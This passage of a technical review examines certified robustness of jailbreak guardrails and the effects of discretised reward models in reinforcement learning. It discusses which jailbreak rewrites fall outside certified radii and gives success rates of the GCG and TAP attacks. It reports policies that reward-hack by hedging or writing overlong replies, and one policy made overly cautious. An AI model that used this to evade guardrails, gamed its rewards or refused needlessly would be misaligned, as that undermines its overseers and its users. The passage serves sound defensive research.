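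They trained three classifiers on AEGIS 2.0, a collection of exchanges with safety labels, starting from the language models BERT (2018), GPT-2 (2019) and Meta's much larger Llama-3.1-8B. For each classifier, they tried one large box around 10,000 harmful exchanges from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated hate speech, and also several smaller boxes around clusters of those exchanges. Every configuration contained a point that the classifier would have allowed, even when they lowered the threshold until the classifier caught all 100 harmful exchanges in a test set.

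No other result was possible for the large boxes, because each one enclosed all 10,000 examples and the classifiers had missed some of these. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama. One missed exchange was a list of sexist remarks followed by an unrelated answer about news articles from Philadelphia. The holes are real, and Kezins and colleagues take such misses as confirmation, but simply running the classifiers on the examples would have found them.

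A box would probably fail even without such misses, because most of it contains no real texts. Its worst corner combines the worst value of every coordinate, which real texts almost never do. If 100 coordinates each add between −1 and 1 to the sum, the sum at that corner is −100, but a sum of 100 independent contributions would rarely fall below −20. This gap grows with the number of coordinates, and Llama's vectors have 4,096.

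The boxes also leave out a lot of harmful text. Llama's box, built from 9,900 examples, contained only 23% of the 100 harmful exchanges held back for testing, while GPT-2's contained 83%. Kezins and colleagues infer that the larger model spreads harmful text over a wider region, but part of the explanation may be the number of coordinates. A new vector is outside the box if any one of its coordinates is beyond the range of the examples, and the chance of this is about 1 in 5,000 for each coordinate. With 4,096 independent coordinates, fewer than half of new vectors would land inside, even if they came from the same distribution as the examples.

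### Gaussian clusters

The second kind of region replaces the box with one or more Gaussian distributions fitted to the harmful vectors, which give very little weight to empty corners. If x follows a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, then w·x + b is also Gaussian. The share of the distribution that scores above the threshold τ is

coverage = Φ((w·μ + b − ln(τ/(1−τ))) / √(wᵀΣw)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With several Gaussians, the coverage is their weighted average.

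| Classifier | Best threshold | Harmful test exchanges caught | Gaussian coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86% | 55% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100% | 80% |

If the Gaussians described harmful text well, the last two columns would roughly agree. But Llama caught every harmful exchange in the test set and its coverage is only 80%, while BERT's two figures differ by 31 points. Kezins and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same test exchanges, which inflates the third column, but hardly by that much. Much of the missing coverage therefore probably comes from poorly fitting Gaussians rather than from harmful text that the classifiers miss. For Llama, the researchers had too few examples to estimate correlations between the coordinates, so they assumed there were none.

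Lower thresholds raise the coverage but also block many harmless exchanges. BERT reaches 100% coverage at a threshold of 0.13, but it also blocks 59 of the 100 harmless exchanges in the test set. GPT-2 reaches 98% at 0.15 and blocks 83 of them.

All of these calculations begin at the last layer, so they don't bound how far a small change in wording can move the vector. That distance would differ between a smooth network and a steep one. Nobody can turn a failing point back into text, so some may correspond to no possible prompt. The study also tested only toxic-language classifiers that the researchers trained themselves, not deployed guardrails such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

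### Voting over incomplete copies

Other researchers adapt randomised smoothing to certify classifiers against changes to the wording itself. The system makes many copies of a prompt, hides a random part of each instead of adding Gaussian noise, classifies them all and takes the majority answer.

Suppose that a prompt has N tokens, that each copy keeps k of them, and that an attacker replaces r tokens. A copy that hides all r of the replaced tokens is identical for the original and the altered prompt. The share of such copies is

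ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from N. In the worst case, every other copy changes its vote. If a share p of the original copies voted "harmful", at least p − (1 − ρ) still do, and the majority is safe when p > 3/2 − ρ. Since p can't exceed 1, ρ has to be above one half. In other words, most copies must hide every token that the attacker changed.

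As with Gaussian noise, the vote is smooth even if the classifier isn't. Replacing one token affects only the k/N of copies in which it appears, so the vote has a Lipschitz constant of at most k/N per replaced token. Hiding more of the prompt lowers k and makes the vote smoother.

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this method to certify that Llama-3-8B will keep refusing harmful requests. They hide only the user's tokens, never the system's instructions, and fine-tune the model to cope with incomplete prompts. They report average certified radii of 14 to 15 tokens when the copies keep 70% of the tokens.

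These radii can't be right. If each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, a single replaced token appears in 70% of the copies, so a model that reacted to that token alone would change the majority. In their proof, Cheng and colleagues correctly derive that the winning answer's lead must exceed 2(1 − ρ). But their theorem and the algorithm that computes the radii use 1 − 2ρ, which is lower by 1. The table compares the median radii they report with the largest radii the proof allows. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

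| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | MMLU accuracy | Largest radius the proof allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 34.2% | 6 |
| 30% | 21 | 56.1% | 1 |
| 50% | 15 | 65.8% | 0 |
| 70% | 8 | 67.9% | 0 |

A model that keeps enough of the prompt to be useful therefore gets no certificate from this argument, and a model with a radius of six tokens answers little better than chance. Certification also takes a lot of computation. Cheng and colleagues used 100,000 copies to compute the certificates, and the full set took about 450 hours of processor time on high-end graphics chips.

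### Longer texts, larger radii

Deleting words extends the guarantee to insertions and deletions, because deletion can turn two texts of different lengths into the same shorter one. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of longer texts, which have more words to spare. In one setting for film reviews, it keeps about 23 words of any long review, deleting 90% of a 230-word review and 95% of a 460-word one. A refined version, AdaptDel+, tunes the number of words kept for each range of lengths. The researchers tested it with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT.

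| Task | Average length in words | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with AdaptDel+ | Average certified radius in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of Yelp reviews | 134 | 69.3% | 56.2% | 0.8 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.1% | 2.8 |
| Spam emails | 228 | 98.0% | 96.9% | 12.4 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 95.1% | 10.7 |

These radii are plausible because the counting argument allows up to 13 replaced words when 95% of a text is missing. Each certificate takes 5,000 runs of the classifier, far fewer than Cheng and colleagues used.

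Spam detection is the closest of these tasks to safety filtering, since spammers also try to get past a classifier. The median certified region for a spam email contains about 10⁷² texts, but all of them are the same email with a dozen or so words changed. Spam is also an unusually easy case, because the signs of spam tend to appear in many places in an email, whereas a harmful prompt may have only one harmful passage. If each copy keeps 11 of a prompt's 230 words, it keeps on average about half a word of a ten-word harmful request hidden in the prompt. Most copies would then look harmless, so the majority vote would label the prompt harmless.

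*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces random words with synonyms, which keeps more of the meaning. A language model first cuts the text down to its most important words. A program then makes 1,000 altered copies and discards those whose meaning has drifted. The method needs only the tested model's answers, so it works with commercial systems such as ChatGPT-3.5, which the paper used. The average radius was 1.6 words for sentences from film reviews, 3.5 for news topics and 1.2 for school maths problems. These figures count changes to the shortened text, not to the original.

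CluCERT's radii are estimates rather than guarantees. The method multiplies the worst-case shift 1 − ρ by a factor γ, which is how often the answer for a copy changes when the copy contains a changed word. Finding the true γ would require trying every possible attack, so CluCERT estimates it from the answers to the original text. This assumes that those answers don't depend on whether a copy includes the words the attacker will change, but an attacker will pick words on which the answer does depend. In separate tests with Vicuna, an open model, two attacks that make small changes to words still succeeded 27% to 41% of the time.

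### Bounding the effect of one character

Abad Rocamora and colleagues limit the classifier's Lipschitz constant under character edits, so they don't need sampling. Inside the network, a text is a sequence of vectors, and they measure the distance between two sequences with a version of edit distance. Replacing a vector adds the length of the difference between the old and new vectors, and inserting or deleting a vector adds that vector's length. They calculate how much each layer can stretch this distance and divide the layer's output by that amount, which keeps the whole classifier's Lipschitz constant at or below 1.

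On AG News, a collection of news items in four categories, their most accurate classifier got 74.8% of texts right. It provably stayed right after any one-character edit on 38.8% of texts, and after any two on 13.9%. Trying every one-character edit, up to 85,686 per text, showed that it actually stayed right on 62.1%, so more than a third of these cases could not be proven. The proof takes a hundredth of a second per text, while trying every edit took 29 seconds.

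The limit greatly reduces accuracy. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, small networks were 86% to 89% accurate without the limit and 63% to 67% accurate with it. Always giving the more common answer would score 56%. The networks without the limit had no provable robustness, because the bounds on their Lipschitz constants ranged from 129 to 2,850.

This method and deletion smoothing were both tested on the same long film reviews. The best Lipschitz classifier labelled 74.6% of the reviews correctly, and for 31.4% it was provably correct under any one-character edit. AdaptDel+, which uses deletion smoothing, labelled 88.1% correctly with an average certified radius of 2.8 word edits, each of which can change many characters. Smoothing gives a much stronger guarantee here, but it takes 5,000 runs of the model instead of one.

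All these Lipschitz classifiers are tiny. Most have a single convolutional layer, and adding layers made them worse. Extending the method to current guardrails would require a bound for attention. It would also require one for the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, because changing one character can alter how it splits a whole word. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) instead uses state space models, which read a text in order and carry a running summary rather than using attention. A contraction constraint makes nearby summaries move closer together at each step.

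### Whether the radii reach real jailbreaks

The sound certificates cover changes of a dozen words at most, and often only one or two characters. A certificate around a plain forbidden request therefore doesn't cover the same request wrapped in a 200-word story, which takes 200 insertions. It also doesn't cover automated attacks in which a language model rewrites the entire prompt until it works, which can change nearly every word.

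Some defences offer broader guarantees by assuming something about how attacks are built. SmoothLLM, for example, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its original guarantee assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a set number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested this assumption on optimised strings of text and on prompts rewritten by a language model. Attack success fell gradually as more characters changed, so the paper replaces the guarantee with a bound on the probability of failure. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) points out that certificates of this kind don't cover attacks that don't fit the assumption.

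Small radii can still be useful against automated search. If a filter blocks a prompt with a certified radius of five words, it also blocks every variation that differs by up to five words. An attacker who tries to improve a blocked prompt one word at a time then learns nothing from the filter's decisions until the sixth change. An attacker who can see the vote share can get around this protection, because the share may fall a little with each change.

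### Smooth and ordinary filters under the same attack

The most informative experiment would run the same adaptive attack on a Lipschitz-bounded guardrail and on an ordinary one with a threshold, but none of the four certificate studies does this. Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked only their bounded classifiers, the best of which kept 48.8% accuracy on SST-2 when an attacker could change one character. Their unbounded networks are about 20 points more accurate without an attack, so it's unclear which kind would do better under attack.

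Cheng and colleagues compared their smoothed model with the original Llama. The success rate of GCG, an attack that uses gradients to optimise a string of tokens, fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. The success rate of TAP, in which a language model rewrites the prompt, fell from 68.9% to 0.8%. These measurements don't depend on the faulty theorem, and they suggest that the defence stops many attacks far outside any valid radius. But the smoothed model had also been given extra training on harmful prompts, and the comparison doesn't include that model without the voting, so the improvement could come largely from the training. Cheng and colleagues also don't describe redesigning the attacks to target the vote. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) reports that another smoothing defence works against adaptive attacks, but that defence smooths a language model's responses,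 which is different from bounding a guardrail's score.

A fair comparison would train both guardrails on the same data, set them to block the same share of harmless prompts, and let the attacker rewrite prompts freely. The bounded guardrail's mistakes on unaltered prompts would then count against it as much as decisions the attacker could flip by rewriting. If it erred as often as the bounded classifiers did on SST-2, where they misclassified about a third of unaltered sentences, an attacker could often get through on the first attempt.

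## Reinforcement learning with rewards cut into levels

With a reward model, unlike a guardrail, every difference between two scores can affect training, and many of those differences are mistakes. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for the name of a 2019 Wimbledon winner. Several answers are correct because the tournament has separate singles and doubles titles. Skywork V1, a leading reward model, gives Barbora Strýcová −1.7 and Hsieh Su-wei −8.2, although they won the women's doubles together. It gives Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3, which is lower than the −18.8 it gives Jack Sock, who did not win.

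Viswanathan and colleagues use "oversensitivity" to mean a reward model's tendency to give different scores to equally good answers. They define discriminative ability as the chance that the better of two answers gets the higher score, and specificity as the chance that two equally good answers get the same score. Oversensitivity is one minus specificity. Two computed scores are almost never identical, so both measures count scores within a tolerance e of each other as tied. In the Wimbledon example, another reward model, ArmoRM, correctly ranks 7 of the 12 pairs of a right and a wrong answer but ties only 3 of the 16 pairs of equally good answers.

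Benchmarks for reward models mostly test whether a model can tell better answers from worse ones. The best models agree with the human labels on 94% of RewardBench and 84% of its successor, RewardBench 2. Only the Ties part of RewardBench 2 has prompts with several equally good answers, and it makes up a sixteenth of the average score.

The harm from a false gap depends on the training algorithm. Most of the experiments below use GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 7.01, 7.02, 7.03 and 7.04 therefore produce the same update as scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes how this division magnifies tiny gaps between the scores of similar pictures when developers train an image generator, and calls the result an "illusory advantage". One remedy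 is to keep the reward continuous and leave out the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that this made answers better and more varied when the reward came from a Bradley-Terry model.

### Quality in whole steps

Viswanathan and colleagues use a simple model to show that a reward model can rank answers perfectly and still be very oversensitive. In their model, true quality comes in whole steps (0, 1, 2 and so on), and the reward is the quality plus uniform noise between −1/2 and 1/2. The noise is fixed for each answer, so it may depend on something like tone, which a policy can learn to exploit.

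An answer of quality 0 scores between −0.5 and 0.5, and one of quality 1 scores between 0.5 and 1.5. The better answer always scores higher, so with a tolerance of zero the discriminative ability is 1. The specificity is 0, because equally good answers almost never get exactly the same score.

A tolerance above zero improves specificity but reduces discriminative ability. The difference between two noise values lies between −1 and 1 and is most often near 0, so its distribution has the shape of a triangle. For two answers one step apart, the gap in scores is 1 plus this difference. The chance that the gap is no larger than e is the area of a small corner of the triangle, e²/2, which gives

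discriminative ability = 1 − e²/2.

Two equally good answers count as tied if their noise differs by at most e, so

specificity = 1 − (1 − e)² = e(2 − e).

The average of the two measures is 1/2 + e − 3e²/4. It is highest, at 5/6, when the tolerance e is 2/3, which gives a discriminative ability of 7/9 and a specificity of 8/9.

If quality has only two levels, a developer can instead replace every score above 0.5 with 1 and every other score with 0. Each answer's reward then equals its true quality, and both measures are 1.

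This perfect result depends on the noise never exceeding half a step. With Gaussian noise, the scores of good and bad answers overlap, so any threshold puts some answers on the wrong side. If the noise has a standard deviation of half a step, the raw reward ranks 92% of unequal pairs correctly and the two-level reward only 71%, by the formulas of Viswanathan and colleagues. For the two-level reward, however, most of the remaining pairs are ties. It ranks the worse answer higher in 2.5% of pairs, compared with 8% for the raw reward.

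Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the average of the two measures is still higher with the threshold, for any tolerance and any amount of Gaussian noise. But the average weights missed differences and false ones equally. Someone training a policy may consider missed differences worse, particularly early on, when there are many real improvements to find.

### Misplaced edges

Cutting a reward into levels makes it flat within each level, with a jump at each edge. With an edge at 0.5, an answer whose raw score rises from 0.6 to 1.4 gains nothing, while one that rises from 0.49 to 0.51 gains a full point. A developer wants this if the edge separates good answers from bad ones.

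An edge that runs through a group of equally good answers creates the problem it was meant to solve. If it lies q steps from the centre of the group, the share of equally good pairs that get different rewards is

1/2 − 2q²

for q up to 1/2, and zero beyond that. An edge through the centre therefore separates half the pairs. Discriminative ability suffers too. If the edge is at 0.75 instead of 0.5, a quarter of the answers of quality 1 get the same reward as the bad ones. In the simple model, an edge that is off by more than about 0.18 of a step does worse on average than the raw reward with its best tolerance, if pairs of good answers and pairs of bad answers are equally common.

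In training, putting one answer in the wrong level can affect the update for its whole group. If one of eight equally good answers scores just above the edge between two levels and the rest score just below it, GRPO makes that answer more likely and the other seven less likely.

A threshold can also be too low for the developer's purpose. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this on a task where a model draws a box around an object. It compares training on the overlap with the correct box, which ranges from 0 to 1, to training on whether that overlap passes a threshold.

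| Reward | Boxes with overlap of at least 0.75 | Boxes with overlap of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail at 0.5 | 30% | 2% |
| Pass or fail at 0.75 | about 63% | 24% |
| Overlap itself | about 63% | about 39% |

Training with the continuous reward also used a different method, which could explain some of the gap. But each pass-or-fail reward did worse only above its own threshold, as we would expect if the policy stopped improving its boxes once they passed.

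### Grouping answers that are probably tied

Nobody knows where the edges between levels should be for a real reward model, and they may differ between prompts. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore set them separately for each group of answers, using a procedure they call reward clustering, which works on an existing reward model without retraining it.

The reward model scores each answer four times with dropout, which switches off a random 2% of its internal values on each pass. The spread of the four scores serves as an estimate of uncertainty. For each pair of answers, the procedure treats both scores as Gaussian and calculates the probability that they differ by less than a set width Δ:

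P = Φ((Δ − m)/v) − Φ((−Δ − m)/v),

where m is the gap between the two scores and v² is the sum of their variances. It then merges answers into groups, as long as P stays above a set level for every pair within a group. The groups get whole-number rewards in order of their average scores. A group that is far ahead of the next one gets only one point more, just like a group that is barely ahead.

For Skywork V1, Viswanathan and colleagues set Δ to 10 and the required probability to 0.8, after trying values on 13 handwritten prompts. If dropout barely changes the scores, these settings put the Wimbledon answers Novak Djokovic (−1.3), Strýcová and Hsieh in the upper group. The lower group contains Farah and his doubles partner Juan Sebastián Cabal (−15.4), who are correct answers, and Sock and Martina Hingis (−21.9), who are wrong ones. A policy would no longer learn to prefer Strýcová to her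 partner Hsieh, or Sock to Farah. But Farah and Cabal would get the same reward as Sock and Hingis, because grouping cannot correct errors in the original ranking.

The uncertainty estimate from dropout can only prevent merges, and it does so for the answers whose scores are least certain. If two scores are more than Δ apart, P is below one half, and the procedure never merges them at the settings used. If they are closer than Δ, more uncertainty lowers P. Merging therefore depends mostly on Δ, which may be why Viswanathan and colleagues found that using 12 dropout passes instead of 3 made almost no difference.

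They tested the procedure on the Ties prompts, setting each prompt's tolerance to a tenth of the spread of its scores. They also tried a crude alternative that cuts the scores at their median. Each cell below lists discriminative ability first and specificity second.

| Reward model | Raw scores | Reward clustering | Cut at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% / 42.4% | 97.4% / 52.5% | 67.6% / 60.4% |
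| Skywork V2 | 98.1% / 45.2% | 96.0% / 50.4% | 67.3% / 60.1% |
| GRM | 97.0% / 41.4% | 82.6% / 78.5% | 66.5% / 59.4% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% / 35.4% | 85.4% / 56.0% | 65.7% / 58.7% |

GRM gained the most, as its specificity rose 37 points while its discriminative ability fell 14 points. The two Skywork models gained much less. In the separate test of how many passes to use, Skywork V1's specificity was only 43.6% with the standard four passes, hardly higher than with raw scores.

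Cutting rewards at the median puts half the answers in each level no matter how many are correct, so it often separates equally good answers. It lowered discriminative ability by about 30 points for every reward model.

RewardBench 2's own accuracy measure penalizes grouping more heavily. It requires every right answer to a prompt to score above every wrong one, so a single tie between the two counts as a failure. With clustering, GRM's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 35.3%. Whether that matters depends on what a policy would have learned from the lost distinctions, and the only way to find out is to train one.

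### Training on grouped rewards

Viswanathan and colleagues first experimented with a reward model in which they had planted a flaw. They collected answers to prompts with precise instructions and sorted the answers by whether they followed the instructions and whether they hedged with words such as "possibly" and "maybe". In most of the pairs used to train the reward model, the preferred answer was the one that followed the instructions. In the remaining 10% or 20%, both answers were equally correct and the preferred one hedged more.

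With 20% of such pairs, the policy trained on raw rewards improved at first, then got worse at following instructions as it hedged more and more. Its reply to a riddle began "You could be a Casino possibly". The policy trained on grouped rewards settled on "I am a Casino" and kept following instructions. With 10%, raw rewards did less damage. Clipping extreme scores, a simpler remedy, worked well with 10% but failed badly with 20%.

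The experiment's setup favors the theory, because the planted preference for hedging was much weaker than the preference for correct answers. If the reward model had rewarded hedging more than correctness, it would have put hedged answers in a higher group, and the policy would still have learned to hedge.

The broader test used four existing reward models, none with a planted flaw. Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on a mixture of maths problems, instructions and ordinary user prompts. They compared raw and grouped rewards on three benchmarks with two strengths of KL penalty, for a total of 24 comparisons. Grouped rewards were better by more than one standard deviation in 10 comparisons and indistinguishable from raw rewards in the other 14. They were never clearly worse, whereas one would expect about as many clear losses as clear wins if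 grouping had no effect.

But each result is an average of only three runs with different random seeds, and some runs collapsed. The results for MATH, a set of difficult maths problems, show how this affects the count. The model scored 47.2% before this training. The table gives the average and standard deviation in per cent.

| Reward model | Weak penalty, raw | Weak penalty, grouped | Strong penalty, raw | Strong penalty, grouped |
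|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

With Skywork V2 and a strong penalty, grouping lowered the average by 18 points. This does not count as a loss, because one collapsed run made the standard deviation very large. Two runs near 50% and one near 1% would give the average of 33.4 and standard deviation of 28.3. Viswanathan and colleagues explain that the collapsed policy answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question, and that some runs on raw rewards failed in the same way.

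The results also depend heavily on the KL penalty. With raw GRM rewards, making the penalty five times stronger raised the score by 9.0 points, whereas grouping the rewards under the weak penalty raised it by 6.4. Under the strong penalty, grouping added only half a point. ArmoRM was the exception: a stronger penalty hardly helped and grouping helped a great deal, although even with grouping the policy ended up below its starting score.

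The results are therefore more encouraging for grouping as a safeguard against a poor reward model than as an improvement on a good one. They come from one base model and one algorithm, GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation and so makes false gaps especially harmful. The experiments don't test whether leaving out the division would have helped as much. Grouping also made training about 15% slower.

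### Yes-or-no rewards in empathetic dialogue

Six months earlier, another team had seen a similar effect on a task with no right answers. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a companion chatbot to respond with empathy. One of their reward models, WorldPM-72B, scored the preferred reply higher in 98% of test pairs. But it also gave higher scores to long replies, and the policy soon began to write longer and longer ones during training until it reached the maximum length.

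Echo-N1 then used the same model to estimate the probability that a reply was better than a fixed reference answer, instead of using the model's score for the reply. The policy now began to exploit length after about 4,000 training samples instead of 3,000. Turning a continuous reward into a yes or no also delayed the problem. The evidence for this is a plot of training curves, so it's hard to tell how consistently the delay would appear in repeated runs.

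A yes-or-no reward doesn't increase with extra length once a reply beats the reference, but a policy can still use length to beat the reference. This may be why hacking still happened, only later.

The same project shows that policies can exploit yes-or-no rewards too. A second judge classified replies as sounding like a person or a machine. One version received only the reply, without the preceding conversation. It classified 91% of the test replies correctly, but the policy learned to sound natural while ignoring logical consistency. The judge passed replies it should have failed, and a two-level reward does not protect against this kind of mistake.

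### Levels in the human ratings

Levels can also come from the people who compare answers. In two public datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, annotators rate how much better one answer is than another, on a scale from −3 to 3 with 0 for a tie. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training uses only which answer won. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains an ordinal reward model, which also learns from how strong the preference is.

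Their model learns a set of thresholds together with the rewards. If s is the difference between the two answers' rewards, the probability that an annotator chooses positive level k is

σ(ζₖ₊₁ − s) − σ(ζₖ − s),

where ζₖ and ζₖ₊₁ are the thresholds on either side of that level. Suppose that level 2 lies between thresholds of 1.5 and 3. A difference of 2 then gives level 2 a probability of 0.73 − 0.38, or 35%.

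Such models apply thresholds to the difference between two answers' rewards, and each answer still gets a continuous reward. They therefore only partly resemble discretised models, though Viswanathan and colleagues call the two structurally identical. The ratings also provide evidence about ties, which Bradley-Terry training on wins and losses lacks. A rating of 0 from an annotator trains the model to keep the two rewards close together.

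On RewardBench, the ordinal model made 282 errors, 35% fewer than the 433 of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. When it ranked a pair wrongly, the average gap between the two rewards was 0.5, compared with 3.8 for the Bradley-Terry model. This 87% reduction may be partly because the ordinal model's rewards are smaller overall. Afsharrad and colleagues penalise large thresholds because they prove that rewards and thresholds could otherwise grow together without limit, and this penalty also tends to keep the rewards small. The gain over earlier methods that use the ratings is less consistent. The best version of the ordinal model had the highest RewardBench average in three of six combinations of dataset and base model.

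In one test, Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds to reward models that had learned without them. These models predicted the exact rating at most 16% of the time, compared with 30% for the model that learned its scores and thresholds together. If edges are placed only after training, the reward model's scores may not contain the right levels. However, they tested their models only on benchmarks, not as rewards for training a policy.

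### Coarse and fine rewards compared

Results from other direct comparisons differ. The strongest result in favor of a coarse reward comes from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), which trained a language model to make fewer false statements. An answer earned 1 if a checker found no conflict with retrieved documents and 0 if it found any. With this reward, the share of false claims in long answers fell from 76.2% to 45.8%, compared with 51.7% under a continuous reward based on the share of correct claims. The continuous reward also cut the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, by 22.8%, while the all-or-nothing reward cut it by 1.4%.

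Chen and colleagues changed the checking method as well as the number of levels, though. For the continuous reward, they split each answer into claims and checked them one by one, while the other reward compared the whole answer with the documents at once. Some of the difference in results may come from the better checker.

*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison, in which only the reward changed. A model learning to answer questions with tools earned either partial credit for overlapping words or credit only for an exact match. It averaged 48.2 with partial credit and 48.0 with exact match, so the choice of reward made no real difference.

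Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) got better results with a finer reward in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They had a language model judge medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria, giving each criterion either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. Ratings led to better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in 7 of 8 with the stronger of two judges, though many of the differences were small. The true-or-false reward was also partly graded, because it added up the verdicts on several criteria.

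The stronger judge's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts, yet they trained better policies. Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute this to ties. With true-or-false verdicts, more answers in a group got the same reward, and GRPO cannot learn to prefer one answer over another when their rewards are equal. Reward clustering aims to give equally good answers the same reward, but training is wasted when answers of different quality tie.

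*What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, suggests when cutting rewards into levels is likely to help or hurt. It recommends continuous rewards when they measure the goal itself, and warns that a policy can increase any other continuous reward without getting better. The overlap of two boxes is close to the real goal, so cutting it into pass and fail only loses information. WorldPM's score rewarded length as well as empathy, so some of the information lost by cutting it into levels was harmful.

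Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, argues for at least three levels, because pass-or-fail verdicts hide any change in the scores that doesn't cross the threshold. Cole stretched a judge's scores away from the threshold in 14 constructed cases. The pass-or-fail verdicts stayed the same in all 14, but adding a third level revealed the change in every case. Changes within a level stayed hidden, and Cole did not find such perfectly hidden changes in ordinary training.

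*Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), by contrast, reduced three grades to two when training a model to write research reports. Its judges marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Strong models agreed less with one another, and with human experts, about the middle grade, so the paper counted it as satisfied for some criteria and as not satisfied for others. Where judges can't agree on a middle grade, keeping it adds another edge at which equally good answers get different rewards.

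## Reinforcement learning with graded and smoothed rewards

Ties between answers can waste most of a policy's training. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and a check scores each answer 1 or 0. If every answer has a 1% chance of passing, all eight rewards are the same on 92% of prompts. If the chance is 50%, this happens on fewer than 1% of prompts.

### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse this problem using the reward variance. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two answers that the policy writes to the same prompt. They prove that when training follows the plain gradient, the time needed to raise the average reward by a set amount is at least proportional to

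(reward variance)^(−1/3).

A thousandfold drop in variance therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. When variance is low, the gradient is small and changes slowly, so training can't quickly leave the flat region. The bound applies to both the proxy reward and the answers' true quality, no matter how accurately the reward model ranks answers.

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still give nearly identical scores to the answers the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can learn arbitrarily more slowly from such a model than from one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly but gives a single good answer a much higher reward.

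They tested this with Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used the reward model ArmoRM in place of human judgement. One of their reward models kept ArmoRM's exact ranking but squeezed its scores together, which lowered the reward variance from 0.26 to 0.11. The policy improved much more slowly with this model than with less accurate models that had higher variance. In the first couple of passes through the data, one of the inaccurate models even worked better than ArmoRM itself. In longer runs, however, true quality levelled off sooner with the inaccurate models and could fall because of reward hacking, since high variance also speeds up learning of a reward model's errors.

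A sharp reward can have high or low variance, depending on how many answers pass the check. If half pass, the variance of a 0-or-1 reward is 0.25, three times that of a score spread evenly between 0 and 1. If only 1% pass, the variance drops to 0.01, and learning slows.

The theorem also doesn't cover GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would cancel a uniform squeeze within a group of answers.

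### Safety classifiers as rewards

Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, argue that a guardrail's score works badly as a reward for training a safer policy. Guardrails learn to give verdicts, so their probabilities tend to be very close to 0 or 1, and the reward doesn't distinguish a borderline answer from a severe violation. They add that judges that reason at length before deciding can instead give scores that are too flat.

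Part of the first problem comes from the sigmoid. Two answers with logits of 8 and 12 get probabilities of 0.9997 and 0.999994, so their rewards are almost equal. Using the logits themselves as rewards would restore the difference, just as dividing the logits restored the gradients in defensive distillation. But this only helps if the logits track severity, and training a guardrail on yes-or-no labels does little to make them do so.

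Jiang and colleagues therefore trained a Configurable Safety Reward Model (CSRM) to judge severity. It reads a safety policy and a conversation, then outputs the probability that the answer is safe. For a category such as violence, a language model lists common types of violation from most to least severe, then writes guidelines that ban more and more of them. The same conversation should score as less safe under a stricter guideline. The researchers kept a pair of guidelines only if a classifier confirmed, with statistical confidence, that the stricter one caught over 95% of what the more lenient one caught.

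They then trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, an early open chat model, on safety policies for five organisations, including a film company and a language-learning service. The reward was the safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score. These are averages over the five policies, from runs with an algorithm called REINFORCE++:

| Source of the safety reward | Safety | Helpfulness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
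| Llama Guard 3 | 0.73 | 4.44 | 3.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, used as a classifier | 0.90 | 3.61 | 3.28 |
| CSRM | 0.81 | 4.80 | 3.87 |

CSRM had the best combined score for every organisation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced safer policies, but they were much less helpful, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to excessive caution.

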